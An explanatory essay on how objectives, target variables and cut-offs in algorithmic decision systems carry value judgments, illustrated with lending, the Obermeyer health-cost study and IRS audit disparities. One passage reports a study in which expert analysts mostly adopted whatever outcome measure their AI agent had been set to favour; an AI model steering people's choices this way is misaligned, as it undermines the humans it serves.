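# Who Sets the Objectives of Algorithmic Decision Systems, and What Values They Carry

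## What an objective is in a decision system, and where value judgments enter

In an algorithmic decision system, an organisation uses a computer program's output to decide something about a person, such as whether to lend her money, interview her for a job, pay for her treatment or check her tax return. Courts use these systems too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 60% of people in the United States live in places where judges consult risk assessment tools before trial.

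The system includes the data, the model, the rule that turns the model's output into an action, and the staff who carry out the action. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, the vendor is the company that builds or runs it for the deployer, and the decision subject is the person about whom the deployer decides. Some systems act with no human involved. In others, a person makes the decision, such as a bank employee who considers a computed credit assessment before making up her own mind. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), finds many of the risks similar in both, since employees without the time or skill to disagree often approve whatever the computer recommends. The study also notes that every such system has an organisation behind it that chose to use it. The system's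 objective is what people build and run it to achieve. They may write it in code, in a contract or in a staff target, or never write it down.

A benefits agency may automate decisions by programming its existing eligibility rules into software, and a school may do so by training a model to copy the marks its teachers gave in the past. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes both from predictive optimization, in which developers choose an outcome, predict it from data and base decisions on the prediction. When officials write the rules, they argue about how much each criterion should count. In predictive optimization, the statistical fit largely sets those weights, and most of the argument moves to the choice of outcome.

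### One loan application, from record to decision

In an invented example, Ana, who works in seaside hotels and earns most of her money in summer, asks an online lender for a three-year loan of $10,000.

The lender first assembles Ana's record (income, debts, past late payments, time in her current job), which statisticians write as X. A model turns X into a score that estimates the probability that she will fall more than 90 days behind during the first year. Liu and colleagues write this probability as R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), where Y = 1 means that the borrower falls behind. Ana's score is 0.12. Among past borrowers with records like hers, about 12 in 100 fell behind.

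To turn a score into a decision, the lender needs a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. It has set the cut-off at 0.10 because it estimates that it earns $1,000 on a loan that goes well and loses $9,000 on one that goes badly, so at a 10% risk the expected gain and loss cancel out. Those amounts are its error costs, since wrongly refusing a loan forgoes $1,000 and wrongly granting one loses $9,000. Ana's score is above the cut-off, so the lender refuses her, although a loan officer can override the refusal. The last part is the outcome, Y, which the lender will never observe for Ana because it learns how loans turn out only from the people it accepted.

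### Loss function, target variable and aim

People use the word "objective" for a formula in the training procedure, the outcome a model predicts, and what the organisation wants. In Ana's case, these three can easily differ.

The formula is the loss function, which penalises bad predictions during training. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is log loss. If the model gave an event the probability p, the penalty is −ln(p) when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. A score of 0.12 gives a penalty of 2.12 if the borrower falls behind and 0.13 if she keeps up. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty over past borrowers. The formula is not specific to lending, and a meteorologist could use it to forecast rain. Developers still have to choose it, and Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) observe in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that they sometimes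 choose one loss over another simply because it is easier to compute.

Developers can also build the lender's preferences into the loss, for instance by penalising a missed default nine times as heavily as a needless refusal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares this with training a model to give calibrated probabilities (of the people who score 12%, about 12% fall behind) and applying the preferences afterwards. A model with the preferences built in suits one fixed purpose, while calibrated probabilities remain usable when the purpose changes. Ana's lender applied its preferences afterwards, so an outsider can find them in the cut-off. If it had built them into the loss, the cut-off alone would not reveal them.

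The target variable is the measurable outcome that the model predicts, here "more than 90 days behind in the first year". The lender would say that it cares about creditworthiness, but nobody can observe that, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives nearly the same example of choosing a prediction target, translating creditworthiness into the probability of missing a payment. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists a different target for the American lending company Upstart, "repayment or future salary". Employers use proxies too. In an example from *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), a firm that wants personable sales staff settles for predicting sales figures, which are easier to monitor.

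The aim is what the organisation wants to achieve, and you can tell very little about it from a model's accuracy. One lender could use Ana's score to turn away people who are likely to fall behind on payments, while another that makes its money on late fees could use the same score to find them.

Passi and Barocas describe a real case from university admissions, "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how much each applicant would pay and how large a discount would persuade them to choose it over a competitor. At some schools, $20,000 covers a year's full tuition for one needy student. The university can instead split that money into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which adds up to $240,000 over four years. This moves aid from poorer applicants to equally qualified richer ones,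 and that objection would remain however accurate the predictions were.

Commentators disagree about what is at fault. Passi and Barocas quote one who argues that the university asked a bad question and got a correct answer. Another thinks that data mining itself prompts such questions. Passi and Barocas find both accounts unhelpful because they skip the intermediate work, in which staff decide what counts as student quality and how to weigh it against cost and diversity. Their criticism seems right, and this is also the stage at which someone could have chosen differently.

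### Where people make the choices

People may choose a target variable almost without noticing. For example, a child-welfare agency that receives a call about a child wants to know how likely harm is if it does nothing. But its records include many children who fared better because it helped them. A model can predict those recorded outcomes accurately and still rate similar children as low-risk. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. They tested whether 11 AI language models from OpenAI and Anthropic deal with it when an analyst asks for a predictive model, using child-welfare, healthcare and employment tasks.

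When the prompt gave no hint, the six older models never produced code that addressed the problem in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not address it. Success rates reached 99–100% when the prompt specified the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure. The newer models nearly always succeeded with just a plain description of the intervention and the intended use, so the result depends heavily on whether someone states the purpose. Analysts may not correct a poor choice afterwards. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned their AI agent to favour.

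The cut-off is a separate choice. Liu and colleagues trace cut-offs either to a limited budget or to error costs. Somebody has to supply that number, and outsiders cannot always find out how they arrived at it. For example, a widely circulated matrix turns scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, into decisions, but Liu and colleagues could not establish how its thresholds were chosen.

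When a benefit or burden cannot go to everyone, the deployer also needs a rule for ranking people. If Ana's lender has money for 500 loans and 800 applicants clear the cut-off, it can start with the safest, the most profitable or the earliest to apply. A housing agency can rank people by how badly they would fare without help or by how much the help would change for them, and the two rankings may differ. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to favour the neediest, but they object that agencies often follow one principle or the other without ever having discussed it. They want the principle stated so that people can deliberate about it.

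The incentives of the staff and firms around the model also affect the decisions. Loan officers at Ana's lender will override many refusals if the lender pays them a bonus for every loan, and almost none if it docks their pay for every default, even though the code is the same. Staff can also defeat an objective by ignoring the model's output. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, employment caseworkers largely ignored computed recommendations about which programme would most help each jobseeker.

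An objective can therefore lie entirely outside the code. Laufer and colleagues imagine a city that can either hire private companies to provide transport or run the service itself. A company would maximise profit, subject to a contractual duty to provide some access in low-income neighbourhoods, while a public agency would maximise access, subject to a budget. Because a constraint rules options out but gives no reason to prefer one permitted option over another, the company will tend to provide the minimum access its contract requires. The two could run identical route-planning software, and someone who read only the software would miss the difference in their objectives. A contract that paid a firm from the savings on refused medical care would also set an objective outside the code.

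### What "value-laden" means

A choice is value-laden when data alone cannot settle it and a different choice would help different people. Ana's income dips each winter, and she has sometimes fallen behind on her bills and caught up by June. Suppose the lender changes its target variable from "more than 90 days behind in the first year" to "debt still unpaid after three years". Ana's score drops from 12% to 4%, and she gets the loan. Another applicant, with a steady wage and heavy debts, goes from 8% to 13% and no longer gets one. Both models may be equally accurate. The lender can learn from its repayment records how often each event occurs and what it costs, but not whether late payments or final losses should count for more, or how much weight Ana's interest in having the loan deserves.

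*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that proper scoring rules, the loss functions that reward honest probabilities, can help a statistician judge forecasts against a declared objective but cannot determine which objective is appropriate. Choosing an objective involves a value judgment, but the choice need not be arbitrary. The textbook chapter's example of an arbitrary rule is a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes, which serves no goal. Predicting arrears does serve a lender's goal, and the lender may have good reasons for it, but those reasons will concern what matters and to whom.

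Such choices can also burden a legally protected group more than others. If most seasonal workers in Ana's region belong to one ethnic minority, a target that counts winter arrears burdens that minority more, even though the lender never records anyone's ethnicity. This effect of a facially neutral rule is called disparate impact, and lawyers use the same term for the doctrine about such rules. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, contrast it with disparate treatment, in which a lender considers the forbidden characteristic directly. According to Rouzer (2026), in the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the doctrine covers practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, so an uneven effect alone does not make a rule unlawful. The choice of target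 variable matters here because, as Passi and Barocas point out, a different target may serve the business at least as well and burden the group less.

The disparate-impact doctrine has lost much of its official backing in United States lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. In October, two organisations whose lawyers include NCLC sued over the Regulation B change.

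### Why prediction and efficiency look neutral

A lender whose system turns away people with uneven incomes will instead say that the system predicts default or makes lending more efficient. Both descriptions sound neutral, but "neutral" can mean two things. A rule is neutral in form if the deployer applies one formula to everybody and the formula mentions no protected group. It is neutral between interests if it favours nobody's interests over anyone else's. Ana's lender can fairly claim that its rule is neutral in form, but not that it is neutral between interests, because the lender bases the cut-off on its own profits and losses.

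Sellers of these systems tend to treat the two as the same. Wang and colleagues found that developers repeatedly claimed accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the hiring company HireVue advertised itself on its website as "Fast. Fair. Flexible." Each claim is incomplete without an account of what the system is accurate about or what it produces efficiently. Upstart advertised that it fully automates about three quarters of its loans. That saves staff time, but whether borrowers benefit depends on what the lender does with the saving.

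"Optimal" is incomplete in the same way. As Laufer and colleagues explain, an analyst must specify a decision, a goal and a set of constraints before optimising, and none of these comes from the mathematics. If the analyst replaces "maximise" with "minimise", the procedure returns the worst option, which is optimal for the new problem. Any decision can be made optimal if the analyst narrows the options enough or frames the goal to suit it. A lender that had already decided to refuse Ana could look for error costs that put the cut-off just under 12%, then truthfully report that refusing her minimised its expected cost. Optimisation therefore gives a decision no legitimacy by itself. Any justification must come from the goal and the constraints, and from whoever had the authority to set them. Laufer and colleagues do not claim that such choices are necessarily bad, and their argument does not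 settle whether refusing Ana was fair.

Researchers disagree about how much justification a deployer then owes. The textbook chapter defines legitimacy as whether it is morally justifiable to use such a system at all in a given setting, and argues that even private firms should give reasons when the stakes are high. Wang and colleagues go further and would presume every use of predictive optimization illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids seven flaws, including poor proxies and the lack of any means of appeal. They base this on eight systems chosen for their impact from 47 candidates, so the evidence is stronger for prominent systems than for typical ones.

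Committees that weigh many factors by discussion also have objectives, though often vaguer ones. The chapter reports a study of housing assistance rules by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, which found that housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely stated their reasons. If officials had been required to name a target variable, they would have had to say what the assistance was for, but they would also have found it harder to combine need and other principles in one number.

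Naming the target does not always reveal the aim, though. A health system that predicts medical cost may have picked a poor proxy for medical need, or it may want to spend less. An audit, a structured examination by someone other than the team that built the system, can establish what the model predicts and whom it favours. Contracts and internal memos may be better evidence of the aim, but outsiders often need contestation to get them. Contestation means any formal challenge to a decision or to the rule behind it, such as an appeal, a lawsuit or a records request.

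## Choosing what to predict

A health system may want to help the patients who need it most, but developers cannot train a model on that goal directly. Someone has to choose a measurable target variable to stand in for it, and teams often choose one that is already in their records. Medical cost is a common choice because insurers record it with every claim.

The choice of what to predict can disadvantage a group in three ways. First, the outcome may be more common in that group, so an accurate model gives its members higher scores. For example, a model that accurately predicts winter arrears rates seasonal workers as riskier.

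Another problem is that the records measure the target worse for some people than for others. Police records count the crimes that officers notice, so they partly reflect where officers look. Suppose the deployer cares about a target, H, but trains the model on a recorded measure of it, Y. If people with the same H have different average values of Y depending on their group, or E[Y | H, group A] ≠ E[Y | H, group B], the model learns that difference as if it were a difference in H.

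The target can also be harder to predict for some people because their records contain less information. When a model has little data about someone, it tends to predict a value near the average, which hides people with exceptional needs. In enforcement, a missing document can instead count as a warning sign, so the errors mostly disadvantage people whose documents are missing.

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. More data about a group improves predictions about its members, but if the target is badly measured, a better model will only reproduce the distortion more closely.

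### Two equally ill patients

Beth and Carol, two invented patients, each have five chronic conditions of the same severity. Their health system has one place left in a programme that provides a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Beth lives near a clinic, sees every specialist her doctor suggests and costs her insurer $10,000 a year. Carol works shifts and lives two bus rides away, so she misses some specialist appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts next year's cost perfectly gives Beth the higher score, so she gets the place.

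If cost rises in proportion to the number of conditions, each of Beth's conditions costs $2,000 and each of Carol's costs $1,400. Beth has five conditions and costs $10,000. Carol would cost $9,800 with seven, so she would need eight to rank above Beth.

The gap lies in the outcome the model predicts, so deleting Carol's race or address from the record would not help her. Neither would a more accurate model, since this one makes no errors. Someone who checked predicted costs against actual costs would find nothing wrong. To see the problem, they would have to compare the scores with how ill the patients are. If the health system predicted the number of chronic conditions instead, the two women would get the same score.

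### Medical cost and medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial product that health systems and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The product used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, the health system asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

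Outsiders can seldom examine such a product closely, but this team had its inputs, scores and training target, along with the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The team asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill, and then whether their care cost the same.

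Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the same score corresponded to almost the same spending in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

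Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients from care even when they have insurance, and that distrust of the health system and doctors' biases also contribute. They did not measure how much each factor contributed.

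To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated a ranking without the gap in health. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital could not use the simulated ranking in practice, because it relied on illnesses recorded in the year that the tool was meant to predict.

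Doctors' discretion did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking people at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted illness within each band would have produced 26.9%.

The team then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

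| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The three models differed much less in how accurately they identified high-cost or sick patients, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have had little reason to notice the choice of what to predict.

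After the researchers contacted it, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained the algorithm to predict an index combining health and cost instead of future cost, with the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

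In 2019 the two sides were working on a better health target and hoped to include it in a later version of the product. The 84% therefore comes from a test on existing data and does not show that hospitals enrolled different patients.

### If the programme exists to save money

A health system could reply that it runs the programme to cut spending, so it should look for expensive patients. Carol would then rank below Beth because there is less to save on her care. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since saving money was at least part of the aim.

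But the defence does not justify predicting total cost. These programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that wants savings should therefore care about avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs found 21.5% of them, against 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, and the group it ranked highest had about 50% more Black patients. Even the model trained on chronic conditions found almost as many avoidable costs as the total-cost model.

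A health system still has to choose between predicting avoidable cost and predicting illness. Predicting illness instead of avoidable cost raises the share of Black patients from 21.0% to 26.7% and lowers the share of avoidable costs from 21.5% to 18.2%. A health system could defend either choice, but it would have to admit which goal it was pursuing. The tool's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, so anyone who defends it as a way to save money is relying on a different goal.

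None of the three targets measures savings directly, either. A patient may have an expensive crisis that no nurse could have prevented. To find the people for whom the programme would save the most, a health system would have to estimate how much enrolment would reduce each person's costs. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid this harder problem by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most.

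### Tax audits and the choice of what to look for

The hospital's target was a poor measure of its goal, but a tax agency may measure its target fairly well and still face a dispute over which kind of unpaid tax to pursue. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied this choice at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024).

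The researchers had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. Ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to examine, so the team also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014. Examiners go through almost every line in these random audits, so the team could simulate what the IRS would have found if it had selected people differently.

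The IRS does not record race, so the team estimated it from first names, surnames and small census areas. Bayes' rule combines these into a probability, b, that a taxpayer is Black, assuming the three are independent among people of the same race. The first estimate of the audit gap counts a taxpayer with b = 0.8 as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The audit rate for Black taxpayers is then Σbᵢyᵢ / Σbᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited return i and 0 if it did not. The second estimate fits a straight line of y on b and takes its slope as the gap.

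The true gap should lie between these two estimates. Splitting returns understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same b. The fitted line overstates it if audits increase with b among people of the same race, which could happen because b also reflects poverty. The team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list self-reported race, and found that both conditions held.

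On that basis, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. By the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. The team found comparable results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and paid up to $6,143 in 2014. The credit is refundable, so the government pays claimants any part of it that exceeds the tax they owe. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than most taxpayers, but in the team's main breakdown these two facts explained only about a fifth of the gap. Between 70% and 73% arose because Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants. Other breakdowns put that share between 32% and 83%. Deliberate unequal treatment is an unlikely explanation,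 since the IRS selected most of these returns automatically and without data on race.

### Why a different target reverses the gap

Suppose Dave supports his partner's daughter and claims her on his tax return. The rules do not allow this because the couple are not married, so he receives $3,000 in credits that he should not have. Suppose also that Ed, a business owner, hides so much of his income that he appears to qualify for a $2,000 credit. Including that credit, he has underpaid by $15,000. Dave's return comes first if the IRS ranks returns by overclaimed credits, but Ed's comes first if it ranks them by total underreported tax.

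The same thing happens on a large scale because the size of a credit limits how much anyone can overclaim, but nothing similar limits how much income they can hide. Elzayn and colleagues simulated an agency that knew every error in advance. When it looked for overclaimed credits, 80% of the returns it selected wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, and 27% understated business income. When it looked for total underreported tax, 27% wrongly claimed a dependant and 86% understated business income.

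The two kinds of error are unevenly distributed by race. By the lower estimate, 26.6% of Black claimants had an error involving a dependant, compared with 16.3% of others. The article does not establish why, but it mentions lower marriage rates among Black Americans together with rules like the one that affected Dave. Very large amounts of hidden business income were more common among non-Black claimants, who were about four times as likely to be in the top 1%. The IRS therefore selects more Black claimants when it looks for overclaimed credits than when it looks for total underreported tax.

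The simulations kept the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%. The figures below again use the lower estimate of the gap.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Known overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
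| Known total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting returns by predicted overclaimed credits is close to what the IRS did. The agency keeps its method confidential, but public documents describe the Dependent Database, its main program for selecting these returns, as a search for people who are not eligible for credits. Together, these points make a good case that the choice of target caused much of the gap.

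Prediction errors widened the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. If the IRS knew about every overclaimed credit, it would still audit Black claimants more often, by 1.08 percentage points. If it had to predict which credits were overclaimed, the gap would grow to 1.75 points. The actual gap was 1.96. One likely reason the errors widen the gap is that the IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's details.

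The IRS has reasons for concentrating on credits. The government estimates that around a quarter of EITC spending consists of improper payments, and the federal budget office lists the credit as a high priority for reducing them. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), an account of an earlier version of the research, reports that some officials also think paying a dollar to someone not entitled to it is worse than missing a dollar of unpaid tax. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. Anyone who considers the two kinds of loss equally bad should prefer the broader target, because audits aimed at it find more money.

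If the IRS chose audits by predicted total underreported tax, however, it would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. Judged only by whether audit rates are equal, this target would be about as unfair as the existing one. The better argument for it is that the IRS would direct audits toward the people who have underpaid the most.

### Dearer audits that find more

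The broader target costs more to pursue. The IRS conducts most audits of claimants by mail and asks for a few documents, while checking a business's income takes more time and expertise. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the IRS spends an average of $369.70 to audit a claimant with substantial business income and $23.09 to audit any other claimant. Changing the target would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. By those figures, the average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to about $345.

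Selecting returns by predicted total underreported tax would also find more per audit. Those returns contained an average of $10,164 in underreporting, compared with $5,952 for returns selected by predicted overclaimed credits. The difference of about $4,200 is much larger than the extra cost of about $310, although the IRS does not collect everything it finds. The racial pattern largely remained when the team accounted for the higher cost of business audits.

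The obstacle is staffing, because an agency with a fixed number of experienced auditors would have to examine fewer claimants, at least at first. The IRS could do more business audits by post, but postal audits can be cheap because the IRS usually disallows the credit and closes the case when a claimant does not answer the letter, even though the person may have been entitled to it.

### Whether tax is missing, and how much

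Developers also have to choose between predicting whether a tax return contains an error and predicting how large the error is. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 30% chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts whether there is an error ranks the first return higher, while one that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because the second return's expected error is $6,000 and the first's is $450.

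This choice affects which income groups the IRS audits. Emily Black and colleagues worked with the Treasury and the IRS to study random and ordinary audits from 2010 to 2014 (*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, 2022). They focused on vertical equity, which means taking proper account of relevant differences between people, in this case their incomes. When they replaced simpler models with more flexible ones, the new models predicted more accurately whether a return had an error, but audits shifted from high-income to middle-income taxpayers.

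They also found that a narrow focus on return on investment can undermine vertical equity. This may be because auditing poorer people by post costs little. If an agency ranks audits by the tax it expects to recover per dollar spent, a small error on a simple return can outrank a large one on a complicated return. An agency that switched from counting errors to counting dollars could partly undo the effect of that switch if it then counted dollars per hour of staff time.

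The evidence on race is more mixed. The early version of the tax study, as Stanford HAI describes it, found that predicting whether someone had underreported by at least $100 led to more audits of Black taxpayers, while predicting the amount led to more audits of others. The later article by Elzayn and colleagues examined the same choice for overclaimed credits alone and found no sign that it drove the racial gap in audits. When the IRS looks only for overclaimed credits, predicting their size instead of their presence seems to change that gap little.

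The IRS had long judged the Dependent Database, a system it uses to select returns for audit, mainly by whether audits changed the return. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the system's main performance measure was the "no-change rate", the share of audits that yield no extra revenue. This measure ignores how much tax an audit recovers. It also counts an audit as a success when the taxpayer never replies, and IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Since the agency uses past results to plan future audits, it could keep auditing people who do not answer letters, believing that they break the rules. The measure therefore works less well for some groups than for others, as medical cost did.

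### What the IRS has done since

The head of the IRS acknowledged the racial disparity in 2023. That September, the agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it would substantially reduce audits of the EITC and several other credits for people on low incomes, as Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* recounts. A year later, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) concluded in a letter published by the Treasury that outside pressure over improper payments had influenced how IRS staff set up their audit algorithms.

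The clearest change has been in the number of audits. In the division that handles most EITC audits, new ones fell 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024, while other audits more than doubled (Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025). Fewer EITC audits mean fewer Black claimants under audit, but they don't necessarily change the ratio between Black claimants and others.

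The IRS has also worked on how it selects claimants. In 2024 it introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database. That August it began a trial that selects claimants by their business expenses, following the finding that more tax is hidden in larger and more complex returns. A second trial was to test a machine-learning model against the existing rules on eligibility for credits. The agency and the Social Security Administration filled in many of the missing parental records, but TIGTA reported that fathers' details were still missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants than for White ones.

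The agency had set no target for reducing the disparity and planned to wait until most of the audits had closed before measuring it. Its managers told the inspector general that they wanted to select people solely by their risk of noncompliance. Noncompliance could mean a wrongly claimed child, any error or the total amount of unpaid tax, and the agency would select very different people under each definition, so the standard is less neutral than it sounds. GAO had made six recommendations, including that the IRS recalculate the no-change rate without the people who never replied. All six were still open at the agency's last update in January 2025.

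Staff cuts then set back the reforms by making it harder to move towards a target that requires experienced auditors. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024 (Reuters, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). Revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2025 (The Fiscal Times, *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts*, 2026). Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (September 2026) reported that the IRS overwhelmingly audited people at the two ends of the income scale, and audited people in the middle least.

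In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an IRS official said that the agency might not deploy one model for prioritising audits because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would produce less data on audit results, perhaps too little to train new models reliably.

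## Setting the cut-off and weighing the two kinds of error

Once an agency has chosen what to predict, it has to decide how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. Suppose a benefits agency has a model that estimates the probability that a claim is fraudulent. The agency can make an error by investigating an honest claimant or by missing a fraudulent claim. Lowering the cut-off means investigating more honest claimants and missing fewer fraudulent claims, so the agency has to decide how bad each error is.

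### Deriving the cut-off

Let C_wrongful be the cost of investigating an honest claimant and C_missed the cost of missing a fraud. If the agency investigates, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_wrongful. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_missed. It should therefore investigate when

p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_wrongful.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_wrongful + C_missed) > C_wrongful, so the cut-off is

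C_wrongful / (C_wrongful + C_missed).

If a wrongful investigation costs 1 and a missed fraud costs 4, the cut-off is 1/5, or 0.2. Swapping the costs raises it to 4/5, or 0.8. Ana's lender used the same formula to get its cut-off of 0.10. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so an agency that cannot put a figure on either error can still set a cut-off by saying how many times worse one is than the other.

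To see how many people this affects, take 10,000 invented claims to which the model gives one of four scores.

| Score | Claims | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 |
| 0.30 | 600 | 180 | 420 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The next table shows what happens at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Claims investigated | Honest claimants investigated | Frauds missed |
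|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 550 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 130 | 360 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 540 |

Raising the cut-off from the lowest to the highest spares 540 honest people an investigation and lets 360 more frauds through, although the model and its scores stay the same. A health insurer's contractor could also change how many treatment requests it reviews by moving a cut-off.

The cut-off of 0.5 produces the fewest total errors, 490, compared with 730 at 0.2 and 550 at 0.8. Many software packages use 0.5 by default. A developer who keeps the default, or picks the cut-off with the best accuracy, treats the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to.

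The costs also depend on whose losses the agency counts. Suppose it set them at 1 and 4 by counting only its own losses. If it suspends payments during an investigation, an honest claimant may fall behind on her rent. If the agency decides that this harm raises the cost of a wrongful investigation from 1 to 16, the cut-off rises from 0.2 to 16/20, or 0.8, even though the agency still puts the cost of missed fraud at 4.

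The formula leaves out the cost of investigating, which the agency pays whether or not the claimant is honest. If that cost is k, the cut-off becomes (C_wrongful + k) / (C_wrongful + C_missed). With C_wrongful = 1, C_missed = 4 and k = 1, the cut-off rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the agency no longer investigates the 600 claims that scored 0.30.

The simplest decision rule applies the same cut-off to everyone (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). The formula gives a single cut-off only if a given kind of error does the same harm in every case. There is a reason to set a lower cut-off for large claims, because missing a $20,000 fraud is worse than missing a $200 one, and a higher cut-off for poorer claimants, because suspending payments does more harm to someone without savings.

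### If the scores are not true probabilities

The derivation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the claims scored 0.30 are fraudulent. A risk rating from 1 to 1,000 can rank claims, but the agency cannot compare it with the 0.2 cut-off until someone works out what probability each rating represents.

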